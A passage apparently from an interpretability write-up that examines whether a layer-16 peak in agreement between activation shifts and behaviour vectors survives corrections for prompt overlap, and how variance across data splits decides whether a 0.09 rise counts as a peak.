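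The peak at layer 16 remains after all of these steps. It also appears with the independent vector, where agreement is far higher than with the wrong-behaviour vector, as expected from a shared middle-layer representation. But the corrected curve rises by only 0.09 from layer 4 to layer 16, compared with 0.40 for the original. At the peak, agreement is 0.41 with the independent vector and 0.62 with the vector from similar prompts. Much of that difference probably comes from using similar prompts to measure the shift and to build the vector.

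Whether a rise of 0.09 counts as a peak depends on how much it varies over repeated splits of the data. Under Varshney's margin of two standard deviations, it would count if its standard deviation were 0.02 but not if it were 0.05.
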